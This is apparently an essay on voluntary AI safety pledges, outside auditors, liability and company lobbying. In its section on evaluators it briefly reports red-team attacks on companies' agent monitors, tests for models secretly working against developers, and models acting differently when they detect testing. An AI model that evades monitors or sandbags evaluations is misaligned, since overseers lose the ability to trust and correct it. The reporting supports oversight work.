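Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it isn't clear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. Still, the government had already punished Anthropic for a contract dispute by cutting it off from military work, so companies may reasonably fear officials even when there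 is no specific rule to enforce. That fear could make companies report incidents faster, but it could also teach them to avoid annoying the administration, which wouldn't necessarily make them safer.

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
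- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask a company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

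The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. Companies have to hire an auditor up to a month before they need any minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to measure them against. The board committee could then meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due, before anyone has had time to test them. The companies did not agree on a date for finishing the first audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January by signing a contract, writing a standard and holding one meeting, without having improved control of its models since September.

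### The case for joint pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges point first to how quickly they can be made. The seven original signatories made their 2023 commitments four months after the release of GPT-4, whereas the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. But companies can still be slow to act after signing. They had nine months to write a framework after Seoul, and eight of the 20 had still not produced one that Stelling and colleagues could score. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, and almost 18 months later the average company could show that it had met about half of them. The accord, whose first deadline was set for three months after the signing, is doing better so far.

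Voluntary pledges are also flexible. Nobody in 2024 knew the best way to write a safety framework, and a detailed law might have locked in a bad one. The Seoul commitments let companies try different approaches, and outsiders could compare them to see which promises were practical. But a company could also write a weak framework and still count as having kept its pledge.

The 2023 commitments applied the same eight vaguely worded duties to every company, including some with few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues suggest using precise duties instead, which would vary according to what each company does. They point to a separate White House pledge from 2024, on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

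A pledge can also serve as a draft for a later law, and all three have some claim to this. The 2023 signatories presented their commitments as a bridge to regulation, and the accord's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Seoul commitments have the best record, since California now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the companies had promised to do in Seoul. Lawmakers could see from the existing frameworks that the requirement was feasible, and companies that already had a framework had less reason to oppose it.

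Pledges can survive political changes that laws and orders don't. The government later withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the 2023 commitments. This is only a limited point in their favour, because a new administration has little reason to abolish non-binding promises.

A pledge could also replace the law it was supposed to prepare for. At the accord's signing, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", and two months later the companies were still working under a voluntary text. Amodei and Altman had both been asking for government rules, so not every signatory wanted to stop at a voluntary pledge.

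### Vague duties and nobody checking

Critics say that voluntary pledges are too vague for anyone to break, and this fits the 2023 commitments well. Under the promise to protect children, Meta received credit for a partnership and no blame for encryption that hides abuse, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether such high-level commitments meant anything. The Seoul commitments were mixed, since it is clear whether a company has met the duty to "publish a framework by February 2025", but the duty to "set a threshold for intolerable risk" leaves nearly everything to the company. The accord is fairly precise about which teams and committees must exist, but not about how safe a model has to be.

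Critics also complain that nobody checks whether companies keep their pledges. Four university researchers published the first thorough check of the 2023 pledge in 2025, and they could use only what the companies had chosen to reveal. Outside researchers also did the counting and scoring for the Seoul pledge. Under the accord, an auditor will at least see information that outsiders can't, although only the company's directors may learn the results.

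Weak monitoring also undermines the main advantage of a joint promise, because companies can match each other's restraint only if they can see it. Like Wang and colleagues, a rival reading the 2023 signatories' public documents could not have told a company that had secured its model weights from one that had done nothing, so it would have been unwise to give up a lead on that basis.

The accord's signatories could improve on this without a new law. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Business Standard notes that these meetings are the accord's only means of arriving at a common method. If the six companies agreed on one set of tests, and each let its auditors tell the other five whether it had passed, they would have a reason to trust each other that none of the three pledges has given them so far.

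## Outside checks and penalties

Even if auditors told companies which of their rivals had passed a safety test, each company would still want to know what the others would lose by failing or cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which companies can promise to be safe and accept a penalty if they break the promise.

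### A promise with a penalty

The game resembles the one Fernández Domingos and Han gave their volunteers, with the same speeds in the main example (1 for a safe team, 1.5 for an unsafe one), but a safe team also pays a small cost each round. The formulas give these average earnings per round, including each team's share of the prize:

| | 10% chance of a setback | 60% chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|
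| Both safe | 51 each | 51 each |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 137 | 61 |
| Both unsafe | 69 each | 31 each |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. Above about 78%, safe play spreads on its own. Between those values, both teams would do better if both were safe, but unsafe play tends to take over.

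Han and colleagues then let the teams make a deal before the race. The deal holds only if both agree to be safe. There are five strategies:

- The punisher offers the deal, keeps it, and penalises a partner who breaks it. If the other team refuses the deal, the punisher plays unsafe too.
- The quiet partner does the same but leaves the punishing to others.
- The cheat accepts the deal and plays unsafe anyway.
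- The honest refuser turns down the deal and plays unsafe.
- The loner turns down the deal but is always safe.

The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever earns more. In the main example, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below an honest team's speed of 1. Punishing also slows the punisher. If it slows the punisher by 0.3, the punisher still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead of the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops, and some cheats survive in the population. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results.

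A team that honestly refuses a deal is never penalized, but it gains no advantage over teams that punish broken deals, because those teams also race when they have no deal. If the chance of a setback is 60%, the refusing team gets a payoff of 31 per round while two teams with a deal get 51 each, so deals spread. If the chance is 10%, refusing teams get 69 and deals disappear.

Han and colleagues compare this with a rule that penalises all unsafe play. Such a rule can also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk range, where they consider it useful innovation, and a regulator could avoid that only by knowing the risk in advance. Voluntary deals don't require that knowledge because teams decide for themselves whether to join. But "useful" here refers only to what the teams earn. If people outside the companies bear most of the harm, as they often do with AI, the companies that openly refuse to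 join may be the ones the public most needs to restrain, and this scheme does not penalise them.

Another assumption of the model is that everyone sees a breach. Suppose instead that a cheat has some chance of being caught at the start, and earns nothing if caught. When the chance of a setback is 60%, an uncaught cheat earns 61 against 51 for honesty, so honesty earns more on average once the chance of getting caught passes about 16%. When the chance of a setback is 40%, an uncaught cheat earns 91, and the threshold rises to about 44%. Patchy inspection can therefore be enough to deter cheating, but only if the penalty is severe.

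### Chemicals without inspectors

The chemical industry has tried a voluntary programme with almost no penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They reported their own progress, but no outsider checked the reports, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

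Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by how poisonous it was, and allowed for a plant's size and line of business. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

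Members also tended to be heavier polluters to begin with. A company with a bad record gains most from sharing a respectable badge, and if nobody checks, it can get the badge with little effort. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, looked for the same pattern in four trade associations' programmes. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, while a forestry programme whose association did expel members attracted cleaner ones. Comparing four programmes in different industries can't isolate the effect of expulsion, but the result is consistent with the threat of expulsion keeping free riders out.

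The record on accidents looks better. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas a slow release of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours, so the programme seems to have worked best where members already had a selfish reason to follow it.

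In the mid-2000s the association made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership, so a company could no longer simply vouch for itself. But the auditors certify a management system. They can confirm that a plant has a procedure for leaks and has trained people to use it without finding out whether the plant leaks less. Under the White House accord, AI auditors would similarly check whether controls operate as intended.

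### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Askell and colleagues used the institute as their example of self-regulation that worked.

The institute sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. They watch the operators at work, interview staff and grade the plant from one (best) to five. The public doesn't see the grades. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how its president presented them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those with poor grades had to sit while their peers learned of them.

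Embarrassment was not enough to make every owner act. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, acted only after the federal regulator stepped in. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left.

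The insurer that the electricity companies jointly own also required membership of the institute and considered its ratings when setting premiums. Federal law makes every reactor owner help pay compensation after a very costly accident at any reactor. Careful companies therefore had a financial reason to press careless ones to improve.

American reactors became more reliable over the following decades. The regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

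| | Chemicals, before certification | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nobody outside the company | Engineers from other companies | Evaluators the company has chosen, on agreed subjects |
| Cost of a bad result | Very little | Shame among peers, higher premiums | Bad publicity, if the result comes out |
| Regulator behind it | Pollution law, but no regulator for the pledge | One that can shut a plant | No US equivalent |
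| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak, since most had a local monopoly | Very strong |
| Effect of one company's accident on the rest | Damaged reputation | Damaged reputation and a direct bill | Damaged reputation and possibly new laws |

AI has two of the nuclear industry's advantages. There are only a few frontier developers, and they know that a disaster at one could lead to regulation of all of them. But they compete with each other. An electricity company in Ohio could send its best engineer to help a plant in Georgia without losing customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn commercially valuable information. Peer review in AI therefore needs people who don't work for a competitor.

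### The Frontier Model Forum and the first outside tests

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI has to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which is useful because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, so it is closer to early Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute. One difference from early Responsible Care is that the forum's members were probably among the more careful companies before they joined.

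Small specialist organisations have done most of the outside checking. The best known, METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and later asked people not to call that work an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

Access has grown since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies still decided which private information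 METR could publish.

METR staff have also attacked the monitoring systems that companies use to catch misbehavior by their own AI agents. One staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system in the spring of 2026. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses, which is decent evidence that outsiders notice problems that insiders miss.

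All testers are limited in what they can find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so an honest auditor could still pass a dangerous model.

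### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Both companies have since published names and at least some of the terms, which are quite different.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff from a second evaluator, METR, had company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A third evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has a narrower job and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants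 Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the top tier and SecureBio in the bottom. Those in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a set subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
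- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The subjects above |
| Time | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
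| Internal access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records for each task |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague, with a few exceptions | Some assessors may speak to approved staff; none can read the internal chat system |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; some results about unreleased models stay private |

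Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if a researcher mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms Zvi quotes, unless it can establish the fact itself. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means that the first person to tell an evaluator about a problem achieves little unless there is a record of it somewhere the evaluator is allowed to look.

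If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, described this as very unlike being an employee. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly dropping. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

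The four projects don't deliver what Altman promised in September, though they are worthwhile and no law forced OpenAI to start them. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI but got only one training run to examine. Zvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is probably the most important question for a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

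Anthropic's terms come much closer to its promise, though METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Excluding architecture protects real trade secrets, but it also matters for safety. Some new designs may make a model's reasoning harder to read, and METR might be unable to tell the public that Anthropic had adopted one. METR can publicly dispute any redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

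Anthropic said a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The arrangement is a weaker check than bank supervision. A bank can't choose or remove its examiner, and the regulator can fine it. Anthropic chose METR, and nothing it has announced would stop it from ending the arrangement.

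### Who pays the auditor

Accenture meets Anthropic's own condition of independence poorly, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. An Accenture team that wrote a damning report would put its colleagues' business with Anthropic at risk.

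Nonprofits have less to lose, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But they still face pressure, because an evaluator that publishes something a company hates may lose access next time. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems.

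An older case suggests that a paid audit can fail badly. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement required it to hire outside assessors for 20 years. In 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. PwC was checking whether the controls matched Facebook's description of them. Facebook had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on a huge number of its users.

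OpenAI has said that its four new projects support its promise of independent assessments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The projects may not be enough to meet the December deadline for hiring an external auditor, because only part of the work assesses the company's controls. The closest match would be a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI and METR had still not agreed on its scope in November.

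A company's contract with its auditor will reveal more than the auditor's name. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, in Homeland Security News Wire, applies that committee's test for agreements to the accord. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. A contract between a company and its auditor could use "shall" throughout. It would be a real improvement if it also named the tests, gave the auditor a right to publish the result and made it expensive to dismiss the auditor early.

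### Public scorecards

Outsiders without any access can still grade companies on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute does this in its AI Safety Index. It collects public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. That December Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose to C+ and Google DeepMind rose to C. Meta and xAI got a D both times.

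Companies pay some attention to the grades. OpenAI filled in the 2025 questionnaire in detail, and the questions may prompt a manager to ask why the company has no good answer. But it is hard to find an example of a company changing a decision about a model because of its own grade. Grades rose slightly in 2025, which could reflect better disclosure or different reviewers and indicators.

Scorecards are most useful to people choosing between companies, such as a researcher comparing job offers or a business choosing a supplier. They are much less useful to a company that wants to know whether a competitor is currently cutting corners, because the panel works mainly from published evidence and a company that cuts corners won't publish that.

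### When a broken promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force once a company makes it publicly, because American law bans deceptive business practices and the FTC enforces the ban. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) sets out the three parts of the FTC's test for deception. There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning roughly that it could affect what the consumer does.

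If a company tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then skips the tests for one model, a customer who chose that model because of the claim has a clear complaint. A promise to pause at a dangerous capability level is a harder case. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's pause policy, so a lawyer for the company would argue that the promise wasn't material. The company could also point out that its policy always said it might change. Deception is hard to show if the company announces the change before acting on it, which is one reason Google faced little legal risk when it deleted its weapons pledge.

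A first offence, or a first cheat in the terms of Han and colleagues' model, usually brings a mild penalty. The FTC typically gets an order telling the company to stop, often with years of outside assessments. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also took away the agency's main way of making companies return money to consumers in such cases. Large fines generally come only if the company then breaks the order. Facebook paid nothing in 2011, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order it had accepted.

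The FTC's inquiry into AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord. The agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices, and lawyers expect it to demand documents and compel executives to testify, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). FTC chairman Ferguson has promised strict enforcement of existing law. He has also warned that companies may be using safety to win rules that would be a "moat" against smaller competitors, so he is unlikely to see their safety promises as a public service.

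Deception cases fit the current FTC's approach better than cases on other grounds. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* explains that the agency withdrew an earlier order against an AI writing tool, objecting to banning a product because someone might misuse it, and now concentrates on false claims. The agency also takes a broad view of what counts as a claim. In its proposed statement on accuracy, it argued that AI companies have implicitly promised consumers the most accurate output they can produce. It should therefore have little trouble treating a written promise in a safety framework as a claim.

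Punishing only broken promises rewards companies that promise little, just as the honest refuser in the model faces no penalty. A company faces more legal risk from "we will test every model for eight weeks" than from "we take testing seriously", so its lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording.

### Making an insurer do the checking

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to inspect the company it insures. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that the law require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research.

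Trout starts from moral hazard, the familiar objection that people take less care once insurance covers their losses. Insurers counter this by inspecting policyholders, making them bear part of each loss, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. If these measures prevent more harm than the cover encourages, insurance makes people safer overall. Trout thinks this is most likely for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers and ordinary business caution do least to prevent those.

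If skipping a month of tests raised a company's insurance premium by more than it could earn from an early launch, it would test even if its rivals didn't. Compulsory insurance would also make a company pay in advance, every year, for some of the damage it could never afford to cover itself.

Whether this happens depends on the details of the requirement. If it is broad, insurers could compete by cutting prices and ask for little more than a completed checklist, and critics of the idea have examples of insurers doing both. Trout therefore wants a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, where each member has a stake in the others' conduct. He would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

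Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to price. Insurers set motor premiums from millions of past crashes, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes, and a premium that is far too low would make the risk look acceptable instead of discouraging it. The insurer would also depend on the same uncertain tests as every other evaluator. Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear without a law, so companies can't be relied on to arrange this insurance themselves.

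### When cooperation becomes collusion

Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal contracts could enforce safety deals between companies racing to develop AI. American competition law is a serious obstacle to a deal to slow down. It bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release fewer products, or to release them later, looks a lot like one.

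A safety motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who cut their prices would build unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said the engineers should take that argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to limit the pace of development because racing is unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

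The suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, by agreeing that none would get ahead of the others. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An agreement not to move faster than competitors can delay safety equipment as easily as dangerous products.

Much of what the AI companies might want to do together carries less antitrust risk. They can usually share research on safeguards, agree on common tests and use the same evaluators, provided they don't also fix prices or release dates. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. An independent auditor could also reduce the risk by telling rivals only that a company had passed a test, without revealing launch schedules or the size of a training run.

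But a joint limit on speed, the measure that Gan's model supports, is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend in court. Each company can decide on its own to slow down, and the companies can agree on how to test. To slow down together, they need the government to require it or to give them explicit legal protection.

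## Companies' calls for regulation

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together, so the obvious alternative is to ask governments to slow all of them. Several companies have asked for some form of regulation. Their leaders may be sincere, but a company can also benefit from regulation in ways unrelated to safety, and some companies that supported regulation in general have opposed particular rules.

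### Four reasons to ask

A company may want to be more careful but be unable to do so alone without falling too far behind its competitors, like a shopkeeper who opens on Sundays while petitioning for a Sunday closing law. If so, it should support limits that go beyond what it already does, accept real penalties, and want the rule to cover its strongest rivals, including foreign ones. It has no reason to stop racing them before the rule takes effect.

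Regulation can also hurt rivals more than the company that asks for it. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, and half from one with sales of $10 million. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a law that put tobacco under federal regulation. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the leader. An AI company that wanted regulation for this reason would probably favour licences and heavy paperwork, and oppose exemptions for small developers.

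Forestalling regulation means doing just enough that lawmakers do not act, or do not act strictly. A company trying to forestall a strict law can be expected to support a mild one that writes its existing practices into law, especially when a stricter one is close to passing, and to lose interest once that threat has passed. In the United States, it can also be expected to support federal pre-emption, in which a national law or order displaces state laws on the same matter, because one mild national law could displace several stricter state ones.

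Finally, asking for regulation may itself benefit a company. A chief executive who tells senators that his own product needs rules looks responsible, and the statement requires nothing further of him. If that is all he wants, we would expect him to speak in general terms, then go quiet or lobby against the details once somebody writes a bill. In a more calculating version, modeled by de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving responsibly under them. The public can end up better or worse off, depending on how costly political influence is.

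A company can have several of these motives at once, and any of them could explain its support for a mild bill. Its response to a bill that would work against its interests is better evidence of its motives.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled the motive to forestall regulation as a game, using pollution as the example. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Their opponents, such as consumers who want cleaner air, then decide whether to pay for a political campaign. If they do, the two sides fight over a law.

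Suppose that a strict law would give the public protection worth $100 million and cost the companies $40 million. A campaign for it would cost $30 million and would succeed. If the companies have already provided protection worth v (in millions), the law would add only 100 − v, so campaigning is worthwhile only if

100 − v > 30.

The companies can therefore keep their opponents from campaigning by providing protection worth $70 million. The first improvements are usually the cheapest, so this might cost them $20 million, half as much as the law. The public gets $70 million, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. If the companies do slightly more than the minimum, both sides are better off than they would be with the law.

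Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off in this way, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Companies do less voluntarily when the threat of regulation is weaker. If the campaign cost $90 million, they would need to provide only $10 million of protection, and if it cost more than $100 million, they would provide none. Using American data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by the membership of conservation groups, grew. One of them, Lyon, also mentions a more innocent explanation for voluntary clean-ups in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, that cutting pollution can cut costs.

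The public loses if campaigners pay the whole cost of a campaign but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose they count 40% of the protection as their own gain. They then campaign only if 0.4(100 − v) is more than 30, so the companies can prevent a campaign by offering protection worth $25 million (v = 25). The public gets that $25 million instead of $70 million.

It also loses if the companies withdraw their voluntary measures after the campaign ends, or if the campaigners overestimate the measures. Both are serious worries with AI, because Google deleted its weapons pledge, four companies weakened their promises to pause, and outsiders can rarely check how well a safety measure works.

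*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* used experiments on environmental policy to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary programmes by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If people react to AI in the same way, a joint pledge is more likely to forestall a law than one company's list of principles.

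### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. He asked the senators not to hold back small companies and open-source developers, which is some evidence that he wasn't trying to shut them out.

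In Europe, however, OpenAI had opposed some proposed rules. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and some lawmakers wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk too, because customers could use them in these ways. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against this in 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote to EU officials. The text the European Parliament approved that June kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and gave them separate duties. Altman had also said in May, eight days after his Senate testimony, that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but he took this back within two days.

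The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a licence would have applied mainly to powerful future models, whereas the high-risk label would have raised the cost of products OpenAI was already selling. But a company that wanted to forestall regulation or improve its public image would also be likely to accept distant rules while resisting immediate ones.

Altman's later statements followed the political mood. In March 2025, under a new administration that disliked regulation, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. He and his colleagues may have sincerely changed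 their minds each time, but the 2023 testimony was not a reliable guide to whether OpenAI would support a licensing bill.

### State bills that companies had to take sides on

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

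OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although Congress was not close to passing any. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to penalise a developer before harm occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it.

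On SB 1047, Anthropic went further than OpenAI, Google or Meta towards accepting a law with some binding force. A critic could say that it weakened the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, though a defender could reply that it helped to make the bill workable.

The next California bill, SB 53, required much less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models, tell the state about serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic, which already did most of what the bill required, had endorsed it three weeks earlier. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable European or federal arrangements.

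Amodei argued in January 2026 that transparency laws were "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a law adds very little burden for a company that already publishes its tests, and it creates a real, if small, common rule by requiring less open rivals to publish theirs. A company that wanted to head off a stricter law would also support one like this, so Anthropic's endorsement is only modest evidence of its motive.

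OpenAI and Anthropic split more clearly over an Illinois bill, SB 3444. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have given companies legal protection in return for documents most of them already published. Without stricter duties, that protection would have weakened the incentive to prevent the harms that the reports describe.

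The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker text, much closer to California's law and without the ban, and signed it in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law and asked for a federal one.

| Company | Bill or rule | What the company said | What it did |
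|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Powerful AI needs regulation | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class |
| OpenAI | SB 1047, California | Rules should be federal | Opposed the bill |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, California | Benefits probably exceed costs | Obtained changes that softened the bill, then gave qualified support |
| Google and Meta | SB 1047, California | The bill would hold back innovation | Opposed the bill |
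| Anthropic | SB 53, California | Transparency is the right place to start | Endorsed the bill before it became law |
| OpenAI | SB 53, California | State and federal rules should match | Asked for other ways to comply |
| OpenAI | SB 3444, Illinois | The approach reduces serious risks | Supported the liability shield |
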